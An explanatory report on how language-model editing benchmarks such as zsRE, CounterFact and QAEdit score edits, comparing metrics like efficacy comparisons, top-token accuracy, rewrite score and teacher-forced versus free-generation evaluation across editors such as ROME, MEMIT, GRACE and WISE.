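# How Model Editing Benchmarks Define Success, and Why They Disagree

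## What a model edit is and what a benchmark checks

Model editing is a group of techniques that change what a trained language model outputs about a chosen fact, without retraining it. Editing is useful because facts change after training ends and models get some facts wrong. A single edit can take a few seconds, while a new training run is slow and expensive. Training Meta's LLaMA took 21 days on 2,048 processors and cost over $2.4 million, according to *Aging with GRACE* (Hartvigsen, Sankaranarayanan and colleagues, 2022).

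Researchers judge edits with benchmarks, which are collections of facts to change, each with questions to put to the model afterwards. Benchmarks differ in their questions and in how they score the answers, and both differences can affect the results. In *Towards a Principled Evaluation of Knowledge Editors*, Pohl, Ploner and Akbik (2025) ran four editing methods on one benchmark. MEMIT came first when they compared the probabilities of the old and new answers, but last when they checked, token by token, whether the expected answer was the model's top choice.

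### Token probabilities and edit requests

A language model works on tokens, which are words or pieces of words. It uses the tokens so far to compute the probability that each token in its vocabulary comes next. After "The Eiffel Tower is in", a model might give "Paris" a probability of 0.60, "the" 0.10 and "Rome" 0.001, with the rest spread over thousands of other tokens (the numbers are invented). To produce text, a program picks either the most probable token or a random one weighted by the probabilities, appends it to the text and runs the model again.

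An answer of several tokens gets its probability by multiplication. If the answer $o$ consists of tokens $o_1, \dots, o_n$ and follows the prompt $p$, then

$$P(o \mid p) = P(o_1 \mid p) \times P(o_2 \mid p, o_1) \times \cdots \times P(o_n \mid p, o_1, \dots, o_{n-1}).$$

If "New" has probability 0.02 after the prompt, and "York" has probability 0.9 once "New" is in place, "New York" has probability 0.018.

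A model can complete a fact correctly without giving the right token a high probability. In *Locating and Editing Factual Associations in GPT*, Meng, Bau and colleagues (2022) collected 1,000 facts that GPT-2 XL, an OpenAI model with 1.5 billion parameters, completed correctly. The right token had an average probability of only 27%. Whether a model "has" a fact, and whether an edit has changed it, therefore depends on the criterion the tester chooses.

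An edit request names a subject, a relation and the new object that the model should give. The running example is (Eiffel Tower, located in, Rome), where the old object is Paris. A template turns the subject and relation into a prompt, such as "The Eiffel Tower is in". *Mass-Editing Memory in a Transformer* (Meng, Sen Sharma and colleagues, 2022) also requires that no two requests in a list give different objects for the same subject and relation, so one list cannot place the tower in both Rome and Glasgow.

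### How editors carry out a request

An editor is a method that carries out edit requests on a model. *Editing the Mind of Giants*, a survey by Hsueh, Huang and colleagues (2024), divides editors into those that change the model's weights (the numbers set by training) and those that leave the weights unchanged and add something alongside them.

**Locate-then-edit** methods try to find where the network produces a fact and change the weights there. Meng and colleagues based one such method, ROME (Rank-One Model Editing), on a procedure called causal tracing. They ran a prompt normally, then ran it again with noise added to the subject's tokens, which tended to make the model get the answer wrong. They then restored internal states from the normal run, one at a time, to see which ones brought the correct answer back. Feed-forward layers in the middle of the network were decisive when processing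 the last token of the subject's name.

ROME treats the weight matrix $W$ of one such layer as a memory that maps keys (subjects) to values (what the model associates with them). It computes a key $k_*$ for "Eiffel Tower", searches for a value $v_*$ that makes the model output "Rome", and replaces the matrix by

$$\hat{W} = W + \Lambda\,(C^{-1}k_*)^T.$$

Here $C$ summarises the keys in a sample of Wikipedia text, and $\Lambda$ is the vector that makes $\hat{W}k_* = v_*$ hold exactly. Of all the matrices that store the new pair, $\hat{W}$ increases the squared error on the old pairs the least.

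ROME makes one edit at a time. MEMIT, from *Mass-Editing Memory in a Transformer*, computes thousands of edits together and spreads the change over several layers, six of them in GPT-J. AlphaEdit (Fang, Jiang and colleagues, 2024) adds a projection matrix $P$ to MEMIT's solution, chosen so that any change $\Delta P$ satisfies $\Delta P K_0 = 0$. The columns of $K_0$ are keys for knowledge that should survive, so the layer's output for those keys does not change. This protection covers only the facts sampled to build $K_0$, usually 100,000 from Wikipedia. It is also approximate, because Fang and colleagues treat small eigenvalues as zero.

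**Fine-tuning** trains the model further on the new fact, using gradient descent to adjust weights until "Rome" becomes probable. The variant FT-M trains one feed-forward layer and computes the error only on the answer's tokens. LoRA freezes the original weights and trains small matrices whose product it adds to them. Both are common baselines, and neither relies on a theory of where the model stores the fact.

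**Trained update networks** learn how to edit. MEND, introduced in *Fast Model Editing at Scale* (Mitchell, Lin and colleagues, 2021), starts from the gradient that fine-tuning would use for the requested edit. A small auxiliary network converts that gradient into a more targeted weight change in one step. This network is first trained on many sample edits, with a loss that rewards the new answer on a reworded question and penalises changed output on an unrelated one. Benchmarks later apply much the same tests to MEND. *Evaluating and Understanding Model Editing for Medical Vision Language Models* (2026), which applies MEND to models that take medical images as input, uses three unrelated inputs per edit to compute the penalty.

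**Added memory** leaves the original weights unchanged. GRACE, the method of Hartvigsen and colleagues, keeps a codebook at one layer. Each entry holds the internal state that an edited prompt produced, a replacement value and a radius. If a new input's internal state falls within an entry's radius, GRACE replaces the layer's output with the stored value; otherwise the model runs as before. A larger radius covers more rewordings of the edited prompt but also more unrelated questions. *WISE* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2024) copies a weight matrix, writes the edits into the copy, and uses a router to choose between the copy and the original for each input. The router measures how differently the two matrices would respond and chooses the copy if the difference exceeds a threshold.

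The simplest editors **put facts in the prompt**, placing a sentence such as "The Eiffel Tower is in Rome" before the question. Since a prompt has limited room, Pohl and colleagues also tested a version that searches a store of edits and inserts the four closest to the question. IKE, which the survey by Hsueh and colleagues lists in this family, adds worked examples of how to use the new fact.

A benchmark that measures only outputs can compare all of these methods on equal terms. It does not detect that GRACE, WISE and the prompt-based editors leave the original weights in place, along with whatever those weights encode about Paris. That hardly matters to someone who wants a better answer about the tower, but it matters a great deal to someone who wants the old knowledge removed.

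### Which answers should change

Take every question anyone could put to the model and ask what the edit to Rome should do to its answer. Wang and colleagues write the ideal as a function with two cases, where $f_0$ is the original model, $f$ the edited one, and $X_e$ the set of inputs that the edit covers:

$$f(x) = \begin{cases} \text{the new answer} & \text{if } x \in X_e \\ f_0(x) & \text{otherwise.} \end{cases}$$

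Whether an edit counts as successful then depends on which prompts belong to $X_e$. The edited prompt and its rewordings belong. Prompts about the Louvre, which is also in Paris, do not, because the edit should leave its location unchanged. Questions about chemistry or French grammar do not belong either.

The two-case formula doesn't properly cover the consequences of an edit. If the tower is in Rome, its country should change from France to Italy, which is neither "Rome" nor the original answer. One of the earliest papers, *Editing Factual Knowledge in Language Models* (De Cao, Aziz and Titov, 2021), is already ambiguous about such cases. It first says that a prediction should change "only if x is influenced by one of the revised facts", which allows the country to change. Its formal definition then requires the new answer on the edited input and an optional set of equivalent inputs, "while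 keeping all other predictions unchanged". Read strictly, that definition keeps the tower in France. Benchmarks designed to test consequences, such as RippleEdits and MQuAKE, came later.

Benchmarks should test neighbours separately from unrelated questions because an edit is more likely to change the answers about neighbours. Meng and colleagues chose subjects that share the old answer because they reasoned that the model represents them similarly, so a change aimed at one could spread to the others. An edit can also affect other kinds of closely related questions. When Mitchell and colleagues edited a small model's answer about the president of Mexico, the model then gave the same name for the vice president.

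That leaves a great deal, including other facts about the tower, facts about other things, and the model's ability to write at all. In the MEMIT paper, Meng and colleagues give the example of an edit that makes Michael Jordan a baseball player and leaves the model producing "baseball baseball baseball baseball". Such a model might pass a test that checks only the first word of its output.

The early literature compressed all this into three properties, and the names have caused some confusion since. De Cao and colleagues asked for *generality*, *reliability* and *consistency*. By generality they meant that the method works on models nobody had specially prepared for editing. Reliability covered both changing the chosen fact and sparing the rest, and consistency meant that paraphrases change too. Mitchell and colleagues redrew the lines a few months later, and their version is the one that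 stuck:

- *Reliability*: the model gives the new answer to the edited question ("Who is the prime minister of the UK?").
- *Generality*: it also gives the new answer to equivalent questions ("Who is the UK PM?").
- *Locality*: its output on unrelated questions barely changes ("What sports team does Messi play for?").

In this report, these are called efficacy, paraphrase generalization and specificity. Mitchell and colleagues averaged the first two into one score, edit success, which can hide the fact that a method handles only the original wording.

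A method can score well on two of the three properties and badly on the third. Wang and colleagues made single edits to Llama 2, a 7-billion-parameter model from Meta, and scored each property from 0 to 1. GRACE scored 0.99 on reliability and 1.00 on locality, but 0.36 on rewordings. A form of fine-tuning that penalises changes to important weights scored 0.96 on reliability and 0.95 on rewordings, but 0.02 on locality.

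### One record from zsRE and one from CounterFact

Two datasets supply most of the edits in this literature. zsRE (zero-shot relation extraction) began as a question-answering dataset, and editing researchers adapted it. Meng and colleagues built CounterFact, which has 21,919 records, specifically to test edits. The two records below are the samples in their paper.

| Part of the record | zsRE | CounterFact |
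|---|---|---|
| Edited prompt | What year was Panzer 58 commissioned? | The headquarters of Gazi University is in |
| Old answer | None given | Ankara |
| New answer | 1958 (true) | Glasgow (false) |
| Rewording | What year was the date for the launch of the Panzer 58? | Gazi University is headquartered in (one of two) |
| Should stay the same | When did the wave hill walk off end (16 August 1975) | Turkish Historical Society is headquartered in (one of ten; answer Ankara) |
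| Start of a free text | None | Gazi University's headquarters is surrounded by |

The zsRE rewording is clumsy because a machine produced it by translating the question into another language and back. The question whose answer should stay the same is drawn at random from the dataset and has nothing to do with tanks. Meng and colleagues found that this makes it poor at detecting damage. CounterFact's ten neighbourhood prompts cover nine organisations based in Ankara, with one bank appearing twice.

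"zsRE" also names more than one task. In the version above, the new answer is true. Mitchell and colleagues took new answers from another model's top predictions, so these are plausible but need not be correct. Their sample record places Mount Andrews in South America. One paper's zsRE score may therefore be based on true facts and another's on invented ones.

Some benchmarks use false facts because a model may already know a true one, or partly know it, and the editor then gets credit for knowledge the model already had. Fang and colleagues scored Llama 3 before any edit, and it already got 37% on zsRE's edited questions, against 8% on CounterFact's. The two benchmarks use different scoring rules, so the gap is only a rough guide, but 37% is a high score for an unedited model. A false fact, such as Gazi University being in Glasgow, starts with a low probability, so a later rise is much easier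 to attribute to the edit.

Using false facts as edits has drawbacks. An edit that places a Turkish university in Glasgow conflicts with everything else the model has learned about that university, whereas a true correction may fit with what the model has learned. It is also unclear what should follow from a false fact. If the Eiffel Tower is in Rome, somebody might have moved it there, or Gustave Eiffel might have built it there. CounterFact mostly avoids this problem by testing rewordings of the edited fact and facts about neighbouring subjects.

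### Updating, correcting and removing

People edit models for at least three different reasons, and a test that suits one can mislead about another.

Updating replaces a fact that used to be true. When Boris Johnson succeeded Theresa May, the right answer to "Who is the prime minister of the UK?" changed, as did the answer to "Who is the prime minister's spouse?", but the answer to "Who was prime minister in 2018?" stayed the same. A good test of an update checks both the consequences and the history, so an editor that removes every link between May and the office should fail it.

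When an edit corrects an error, the old answer was never true, so it should disappear from every context where the model gave it as the answer to that question. De Cao and colleagues, for example, describe a model that gave "Namibia" as the capital of Namibia, which they edited to "Windhoek". Errors also tend to turn up one after another once a model is in use, so a tester has to check that earlier corrections have survived later ones. Hartvigsen and colleagues criticise the field's reliance on synthetic edits and test on mistakes that models actually made, including 1,392 edits drawn from machine-written biographies with false sentences.

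Removal differs most, because it need not involve a new answer. Pohl and colleagues count unlearning, which aims to stop a model from producing private or harmful information, as a kind of model editing. Success here means that the old answer is absent, which a high score for a replacement does not show. Suppose an edited model gives "Rome" a probability of 0.55 and "Paris" 0.30. Rome is the top answer, so the edit passes an efficacy test. But about three in ten random samples will still produce "Paris", so someone looking for the old answer can find it by sampling repeatedly.

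Moving the Eiffel Tower to Rome serves none of these purposes, but it is a useful example because everybody knows the right answer and can easily see which other facts should change with the tower's location and which should stay the same. The last two rows of the table cover a different request, which is to remove the tower's location without replacing it.

| Type of test | Question about the Eiffel Tower | Result that passes |
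|---|---|---|
| Efficacy | The Eiffel Tower is in | Rome |
| Paraphrase generalization | Which city do I visit to see the Eiffel Tower? | Rome |
| Ripple effects | In which country is the Eiffel Tower? | Italy |
| Specificity: neighbourhood prompt | The Louvre is in | Paris |
| Specificity: same subject, other fact | What is the Eiffel Tower made of? | Iron, if that was the answer before |
| Specificity: unrelated fact | What is the capital of Namibia? | Same answer as before the edit |
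| Fluency | Write a paragraph about visiting the Eiffel Tower. | Readable text, without "Rome Rome Rome" |
| Retention in sequential editing | Where is the Eiffel Tower? (after 1,000 further edits) | Still Rome |
| Erasure | Where is the Eiffel Tower? (many random draws and rewordings) | Paris does not come up more often than a guess would |
| Relearning test | Where is the Eiffel Tower? (after a little further training) | Paris returns no faster than in a model that never learned it |

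## Scoring the edited fact: likelihood comparisons, top answers and the rewrite score

Efficacy, or success on the edited prompt, is the simplest property to test. But researchers calculate it in several ways, and the same edit can pass under one formula and fail under another.

In an invented example, a model given the prompt "The Eiffel Tower is in" assigns "Paris" a probability of 0.80 and "Rome" 0.02 before the edit. Afterwards "Rome" has 0.30, "Paris" has 0.25 and "the" has 0.35, with the remaining 0.10 spread over other tokens. "Rome" has become much more likely and has overtaken "Paris", but "the" is the most likely next token.

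### Four scores for one edit

On CounterFact, Meng and colleagues compare two answers. An edit succeeds if the edited model gives the new object a higher probability than the old one:

$$P(o_{\text{new}} \mid p) > P(o_{\text{old}} \mid p).$$

The **efficacy score** is the percentage of edits that meet this condition. The edit to Rome meets it, since 0.30 is more than 0.25. The **efficacy magnitude** is the average of the difference $P(o_{\text{new}} \mid p) - P(o_{\text{old}} \mid p)$ over all edits. For this edit, the difference is 0.05, up from −0.78 before the edit.

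On zsRE, only the model's top choice counts. If the new answer has $n$ tokens, its **top-token accuracy** is the share of them that the model ranks first:

$$\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} \mathbb{1}\left[\,o_i = \arg\max_{v} P(v \mid p, o_1, \dots, o_{i-1})\right].$$

The symbol $\mathbb{1}$ stands for 1 if the statement in brackets is true and 0 if it is false. An answer with three of its four tokens ranked first scores 0.75, in an example from Pohl and colleagues. "Rome" is a single token and "the" outranks it, so the edit scores 0. (With longer answers, the tester feeds in the correct earlier tokens, which can inflate the score.)

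The zero may be harsh, because a model that starts with "the" might go on to write "the centre of Rome", as the editor wanted. But it might also write "the centre of Paris", and next-token probabilities cannot separate the two cases.

Hase, Bansal and colleagues (2023), in *Does Localization Inform Editing?*, use a third approach, the **rewrite score**. It divides the rise in the new answer's probability by the largest rise possible. With $P_0$ for the original model and $P$ for the edited one,

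$$\text{rewrite score} = \frac{P(o_{\text{new}} \mid p) - P_0(o_{\text{new}} \mid p)}{1 - P_0(o_{\text{new}} \mid p)} = \frac{0.30 - 0.02}{1 - 0.02} \approx 0.29.$$

A score of 0 means the probability of the new answer did not change, and 1 means the new answer became certain. The score is negative if the edit makes the new answer less likely.

Hase and colleagues replaced the magnitude for two reasons. They wanted to study edits that have no pair of competing answers, such as deleting a fact, where a difference between two answers would not always make sense. They also wanted scores that are comparable across facts. An answer whose probability starts at 0.02 can gain up to 0.98, while one that starts at 0.40 can gain only 0.60. A rise of 0.28 is 29% of the possible gain in the first case and 47% in the second.

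Whichever score one prefers, Paris keeps a probability of 0.25, so the edit has not erased the old answer.

### Where the scores disagree

The table gives several possible results of the same edit request, again with invented numbers. "Rome" starts at 0.02 in every row.

| Rome after | Paris after | Most probable token | Rome beats Paris? | Difference | Rome ranked first? | Rewrite score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
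| 0.97 | 0.01 | Rome | Yes | 0.96 | Yes | 0.97 |
| 0.45 | 0.46 | Paris | No | −0.01 | No | 0.44 |
| 0.30 | 0.25 | the (0.35) | Yes | 0.05 | No | 0.29 |
| 0.30 | 0.05 | Rome | Yes | 0.25 | Yes | 0.29 |
| 0.003 | 0.001 | a stray symbol (0.60) | Yes | 0.002 | No | −0.02 |

For one-token answers, ranking first is the stricter of the two yes-or-no tests, because an answer that is more likely than every other token is also more likely than the old answer. If the rewrite score is above 0.5, the new answer has more than half of the probability and must pass both tests. A score below 0.5 doesn't guarantee passing either test. The third and fourth rows have the same rewrite score, but Rome ranks first in only one of them. The second row has a higher rewrite score than either and fails both tests.

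The last row is the most worrying because the edit has broken the model, which now mostly produces a stray symbol. Rome is less likely than before the edit, but Paris has fallen further, so the edit still passes the comparison.

### High scores and broken models

Passing the comparison is often easier than the example suggests. Meng and colleagues report that in GPT-2 XL, before any edit, the true objects in CounterFact are on average only 4.8 percentage points more probable than the false ones. Most prompts therefore have no strongly preferred answer like Paris at 0.80, and a small change in probability can put the new object ahead. In 22.2% of records, the false object is more probable even before the edit.

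Since most methods do well on the comparison, the magnitude can separate methods with similar efficacy scores. In the same experiments, MEND and a fine-tuning method that limits how far each weight can move both had an efficacy score of 99.1%, but their magnitudes were 70.9 and 91.5 points. ROME had an efficacy score of 100% and a magnitude of 97.9 points. KE, an early trained update network, had a wider gap between the two measures, with an efficacy score of 84.3% and a magnitude of only 33.9 points.

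The same edits can score much lower on the top-answer test than on the likelihood comparison. In *DeltaEdit*, Cao, Cai and colleagues (2025) made 3,000 CounterFact edits one after another and scored them both ways. On GPT-2 XL, the new object was more likely than the old one in 67.8% of MEMIT's edits but was the top answer in only 25.7%. Fine-tuning on the 8-billion-parameter Llama 3 scored 81% on the likelihood comparison and 9.6% on the top-answer test. The gap was smaller for AlphaEdit, which copes better with long sequences of edits and scored 98.4% and 85.9% on GPT-2 XL.

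With MEMIT on Llama 3, 50.3% of edits passed the comparison and none passed the top-answer test. A comparison score near 50% is roughly what chance would produce, so it may not mean that half the edits worked. If the edits have ruined the model, both objects have tiny probabilities, and either one may happen to be larger.

Results in *Norm Anchors Make Model Edits Last* (Liu, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) support this explanation. After all 20,877 of the paper's CounterFact edits were applied in sequence, MEMIT on Llama 3 scored 50.95% on efficacy and 49.05% on specificity, which add up to exactly 100%. CounterFact's specificity test reverses the efficacy comparison, because the old object should still beat the new one when the prompt is about a neighbouring subject. A model that produces much the same output whatever the prompt would favour the same object in both tests, so each record would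 pass one and fail the other, and the two scores would add up to 100%. MEMIT's scores on Qwen2.5 and GPT-J also add up to 100%, allowing for rounding.

This makes the efficacy score misleading as a measure of damage. Unedited Llama 3 scored 7.18% in the same experiment, so ruining the model raised its efficacy by more than 40 points. The combined score that Meng and colleagues, and later Liu and colleagues, use to summarise CounterFact results has the same problem. It is the harmonic mean of efficacy, paraphrase generalization and specificity, and it comes to about 12 for the untouched model and 50 for the one MEMIT ruined when calculated from Liu and colleagues' figures. They treat a combined score of 60 or less as a collapse, which is sensible because a model can get 50 by chance. On zsRE, where only top answers count, MEMIT's efficacy on Llama 3 was 0.95%.

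### Does it help to know where a fact is stored?

Hase and colleagues developed the rewrite score to test an assumption behind ROME and MEMIT, which edit layers that causal tracing identified as important for recalling facts. If tracing shows where a model stores a fact, an edit should work best in the layers with the strongest tracing effect.

Causal tracing measures how far restoring internal states brings back an answer that noise has suppressed. To compare facts, Hase and colleagues expressed the recovery as a fraction of the probability lost:

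$$\text{tracing effect} = \frac{P_{\text{restored}}(o_{\text{true}}) - P_{\text{noisy}}(o_{\text{true}})}{P_{\text{clean}}(o_{\text{true}}) - P_{\text{noisy}}(o_{\text{true}})}.$$

In one example, the model gives "Seattle" a probability of 0.923 as the location of the Space Needle, and noise cuts this to 0.001. If restoring some states raised it to 0.462, the tracing effect would be 0.5.

They used 652 CounterFact facts that GPT-J, a model with 6 billion parameters and 28 layers, completed correctly. For each fact, they measured the tracing effect around each layer by restoring five neighbouring layers at a time and keeping the largest effect across the prompt's tokens. They then used ROME to edit the fact separately at each of nine layers, ranging from the first to the last, and recorded the rewrite score for each edit.

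Contrary to expectation, facts with stronger tracing effects did not have higher rewrite scores. At layer 6, which ROME usually edits in GPT-J, the correlation was slightly negative (−0.13), and at most other layers it was close to zero. ROME and MEMIT normally edit somewhere in layers 4 to 9, and these edits worked even though the tracing effect for many facts peaked elsewhere, for example in layers 1 to 3 or 16 to 20.

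Hase and colleagues also used regression to measure how much of the variation in rewrite scores each factor explained. The choice of layer alone explained 94.7%, and the tracing effect alone explained 1.6%. Together they explained 94.8%, so the tracing effect added 0.1 percentage points to what the layer explained.

Much of the variation behind the 94.7% figure must come from edits to the last layer, because ROME's average rewrite score was above 96% at every other layer tested. That left little for tracing to explain among the other layers. The paraphrase score, which applies the same formula to reworded prompts, leaves more room for differences. By that score, the layer explained only 27.9% of the variation, and tracing added 2.4 points. Tracing therefore adds very little under either score, but the layer explains nearly all the variation only under the rewrite score.

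The result also held up in other checks. The correlation at layer 6 was −0.006 when Meng and colleagues' magnitude replaced the rewrite score and tracing effects were left unscaled. On zsRE, the layer explained 79.5% of the variation in rewrite scores, while tracing explained 4.2%. Hase and colleagues also tested whether the result arose because most facts are spread over so many layers that any edit reaches part of them. For the 74 facts whose tracing effects were concentrated in a few layers, tracing added only 0.2 points to the variation explained.

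They suggest this happens because an edit at one layer can override information that the model picks up at other layers. Tracing may then correctly show where a fact passes through the network without showing the best place to change it. They tested only two models, with short English prompts, and warn that larger models may behave differently.

Later work supports the view that the choice of layer matters. Datta, Liu and Chhabra (2026), in *Golden Layers and Where to Find Them*, used an improved version of ROME to compare the best single layer for a whole dataset with the best layer for each fact. On WikiBio, a dataset of biographical facts, GPT-2 XL scored 0.83 with the single layer, 0.89 with layers chosen for each fact, and 0.69 when causal tracing chose the layer. But the best layer depends on the measure. For CounterFact edits on GPT-2 XL, layer 18 gave the highest accuracy on the edited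 prompt, while layer 47, the last, changed other answers the least.

### Injecting, erasing, amplifying and forcing a fact

Replacing a fact might be the wrong task for causal tracing, which measures how the model recovers the *true* answer. Hase and colleagues therefore compared five tasks, shown here with the Eiffel Tower:

- **Error injection** is the usual kind of edit, which makes "Rome" more probable.
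- **Tracing reversal** takes the answer that the model gives when the subject is noisy, and makes it the answer to the normal prompt.
- **Fact erasure** makes "Paris" less probable, with no replacement.
- **Fact amplification** makes "Paris" more probable than it already is.
- **Fact forcing** adds noise to "Eiffel Tower" and trains the model to answer "Paris" regardless. It has little practical use, but it closely matches what causal tracing does.

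They kept the rewrite score for all five and changed the target answer. In amplification, for example, raising "Paris" from 0.80 to 0.95 achieves 0.15 of a possible 0.20, a score of 0.75. In erasure the probability should fall, so the natural equivalent is the share of the old answer's probability that the edit removes:

$$\frac{P_0(o_{\text{old}} \mid p) - P(o_{\text{old}} \mid p)}{P_0(o_{\text{old}} \mid p)} = \frac{0.80 - 0.25}{0.80} \approx 0.69.$$

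The edit from the start of the section thus scores 0.29 as an injection and 0.69 as an erasure. The erasure score seems high, given that the model still has a one-in-four chance of producing the old answer.

For the erasure task, Hase and colleagues kept only the 489 of the 652 facts whose true answer had a probability of at least 0.02, so that there was something to remove. In the other 163 cases, GPT-J wrote the true answer somewhere in its first 36 tokens, even though it gave that answer less than a 2% chance of coming immediately after the prompt. A low probability right after the prompt is therefore weak evidence that a model lacks a fact, since a quarter of the facts in this sample would have looked absent before any editing.

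The next table shows what percentage of the variation in rewrite scores the choice of layer explained on its own. The number in brackets is the gain, in percentage points, from adding the tracing effect. The fine-tuning methods limit how much each weight can change.

| Task | Fine-tuning, one layer | Fine-tuning, five layers | ROME | MEMIT, five layers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Error injection | 75.6 (+0.2) | 77.5 (+0.2) | 94.7 (+0.1) | 67.7 (+0.1) |
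| Tracing reversal | 6.7 (+0.0) | 75.1 (+0.1) | 29.4 (+1.5) | 21.2 (+0.6) |
| Fact erasure | 64.3 (+0.3) | 69.8 (+0.2) | 85.7 (+0.0) | 92.5 (+0.0) |
| Fact amplification | 38.3 (+1.0) | 42.4 (+1.1) | 88.0 (+0.0) | 90.5 (+0.1) |
| Fact forcing | 69.7 (+2.7) | 63.4 (+3.2) | 42.2 (+0.3) | 34.5 (+0.9) |

Tracing helped most with fact forcing, the task designed to resemble it, and even there it added at most 3.2 points. It added no more than 0.3 points for erasure, the task most relevant to removing knowledge, even though finding where a model stores a fact would seem to help in deleting it. This result covers only the probability of the true answer on the edited prompt, so tracing might still help with a more thorough kind of removal.

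### One name for different scores

Papers use the same names for these different measurements, sometimes within one table. Meng and colleagues report an efficacy of 22.2% for unedited GPT-2 XL on both zsRE and CounterFact, but the match is a coincidence. The zsRE figure is how often the model's top choice was the requested answer, which is true in that dataset. The CounterFact figure is the percentage of records in which the model gave a false object a higher probability than the true one.

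Recent work still uses one name for different measures. Liu and colleagues print a column headed "Eff." for each benchmark, and their appendix defines it as top-answer accuracy on zsRE and as the two-way comparison on CounterFact. On Llama 3, AlphaEdit scores 66.27 on CounterFact and 22.30 on zsRE, but this gap doesn't show that it handles CounterFact much better. The CounterFact score is only about 16 points above chance on a two-way comparison, while chance on zsRE is close to zero. Cao and colleagues avoid the confusion by adding the subscripts "larger" and "top" to the word "efficacy" and reporting both measures for CounterFact.

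The word "rewrite" also refers to different measures. Hase and colleagues' rewrite score measures how much the edit raises the probability of the new answer. Datta and colleagues' "rewrite accuracy", which they use on both CounterFact and zsRE, is the share of answer tokens that the model ranks first. The edit to Rome has a rewrite score of 0.29 and a rewrite accuracy of 0.

Papers define the two-way comparison differently. Meng and colleagues compare the new object with the true one listed in the dataset, while Liu and colleagues' appendix describes the old object as the model's own output before the edit. The listed object and the model's output can easily differ, because GPT-J gave the listed object within 36 tokens for only 32.6% of the CounterFact prompts that Hase and colleagues tried. If a model originally placed the Eiffel Tower in London, an edit changing the location to Rome could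 make Rome more probable than Paris, the listed object, and still leave London as the most probable answer.

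## Reading the answer: supplied answer tokens versus free generation

The scores so far all come from the probabilities a model assigns to an answer chosen by the tester, but a user sees only the text the model writes. The scores and the text can differ a lot because many editing papers use **teacher forcing**, which scores each answer token after feeding the model the correct preceding tokens. In free generation, the model produces each token based on those it has already written.

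### Two thirds for an answer the model never writes

Suppose an edit request moves the Eiffel Tower to Rio de Janeiro, and the model's vocabulary splits the name into "Rio", "de" and "Janeiro". The edit fails completely, so the model still places the tower in Paris. A test with teacher forcing then goes like this:

1. The tester gives the model "The Eiffel Tower is in". The model's top choice is "Paris" instead of "Rio", so the first token is wrong.
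2. The tester ignores "Paris" and gives the model "The Eiffel Tower is in Rio". The top choice is "de", which is correct.
3. The tester gives it "The Eiffel Tower is in Rio de". The top choice is "Janeiro", which is also correct.

The failed edit scores two thirds, even though in free generation the model would write something like "Paris, France" and never mention Rio. The two correct tokens show only that the model can complete the name of a Brazilian city, which it could do before the edit.

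In practice, the tester can replace the three separate steps with a single pass through the model. *Are We Evaluating the Edit Locality of LLM Model Editing Properly?* (2026) explains that the tester joins the question to the whole correct answer, and the model then gives a prediction for every answer token in that one pass.

A perfect score is more trustworthy than a partial one. If the model ranks every answer token first, always picking the most probable token will produce exactly that answer, because the supplied text matches the model's own text at each step. Teacher forcing inflates results by giving partial credit for answers the model would not write and by ending the test at the last answer token, so later mistakes do not count.

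Scores for unedited models show how much credit a test gives without any editing. Pohl and colleagues found that unedited GPT-J scored 0.278 on zsRE with supplied tokens but 0.066 when it generated the answer itself. *The Model Agreed, But Didn't Learn* (Gu, Huang and colleagues, 2026) reports that an unedited 8-billion-parameter Llama 3 scored 45.7% on zsRE with supplied tokens and 18.1% without. The 37% that Fang and colleagues measured for unedited Llama 3 on zsRE probably also includes some credit that comes from supplied tokens.

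Teacher forcing began as a training technique that helps keep learning stable. Yang, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *The Mirage of Model Editing*, traced its use in editing tests to the evaluation code published with ROME and IKE, which later papers copied. EasyEdit, a toolkit for running editors, also used it but now supports free generation as well.

### From 96.8% to 38.5%

To measure the effect, Yang and colleagues built a dataset called QAEdit from three question-answering collections: Natural Questions, whose questions people typed into Google, TriviaQA, and SimpleQA. It has 19,249 questions, and the edit targets are the true answers. For example, one question asks whom Grete Stern married, and the target is Horacio Coppola. For each model, they kept only the questions it got wrong before editing, which left between 10,213 and 12,715 per model.

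The experiments covered six editors (FT-M, MEND, a corrected version of ROME, MEMIT, GRACE and WISE) on Llama-2-7b-chat, Mistral-7b and Llama-3-8b. MEND was not tested on Llama-3-8b because the two are incompatible. Every edit started from a fresh copy of the original model, so earlier edits could not interfere.

Under the usual test, the six editors averaged 96.8% on QAEdit with Llama-2-7b-chat. When Yang and colleagues marked what the edited models actually wrote, the average was 38.5%. Over all three models, it fell from 95.6% to 38.9%. The new dataset explains little of this, because the averages also fell on the older ones, from 95.6% to 43.8% on zsRE and from 96.5% to 55.7% on CounterFact. (They fall much further, to about 10%, when 1,000 edits accumulate in one model.)

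The usual test gives the model the bare question, supplies the answer tokens, stops at the length of the target answer and scores the share of tokens that match. The paper's alternative, WILD (Without Intervention, Live Decoding), puts an instruction before the question and lets the model generate its own answer. The answer ends at a natural stopping point, such as a full stop, a new line or an end-of-text marker. GPT-4o-mini, an OpenAI model, then grades the answer as right or wrong.

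An answer that makes no sense can still score well on the share of matching tokens. In an example from the paper, the question is who wrote the song "If I Were a Boy", and the target is "BC Jean and Toby Gad". When the answer tokens are supplied, the model predicts "Beyoncé Jean is Toby Gad", which scores three out of five. When it generates freely, it writes "Beyoncé is the writer".

### The four choices, one at a time

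To separate the effects, Yang and colleagues changed one choice at a time on 3,000 QAEdit questions with Llama-3-8b. The table lists their results from the usual test in the first row to WILD in the last.

| Prompt | Answer tokens | Output ends at | Marking | FT-M | ROME | MEMIT | GRACE | WISE |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bare question | Supplied | Target length | Share of tokens | 1.000 | 0.985 | 0.965 | 0.998 | 0.908 |
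| Bare question | Generated | Target length | Share of tokens | 1.000 | 0.967 | 0.929 | 0.996 | 0.765 |
| Bare question | Generated | Target length | LLM judge | 1.000 | 0.954 | 0.886 | 0.992 | 0.700 |
| Bare question | Generated | Natural stop | LLM judge | 0.202 | 0.478 | 0.461 | 0.301 | 0.046 |
| With instruction | Supplied | Target length | Share of tokens | 0.937 | 0.930 | 0.907 | 0.412 | 0.838 |
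| With instruction | Generated | Target length | Share of tokens | 0.800 | 0.851 | 0.786 | 0.036 | 0.592 |
| With instruction | Generated | Target length | LLM judge | 0.751 | 0.783 | 0.704 | 0.003 | 0.482 |
| With instruction | Generated | Natural stop | LLM judge | 0.528 | 0.556 | 0.529 | 0.000 | 0.108 |

(The paper gives slightly different figures elsewhere for two entries in the seventh row: 0.789 for ROME and 0.707 for MEMIT.)

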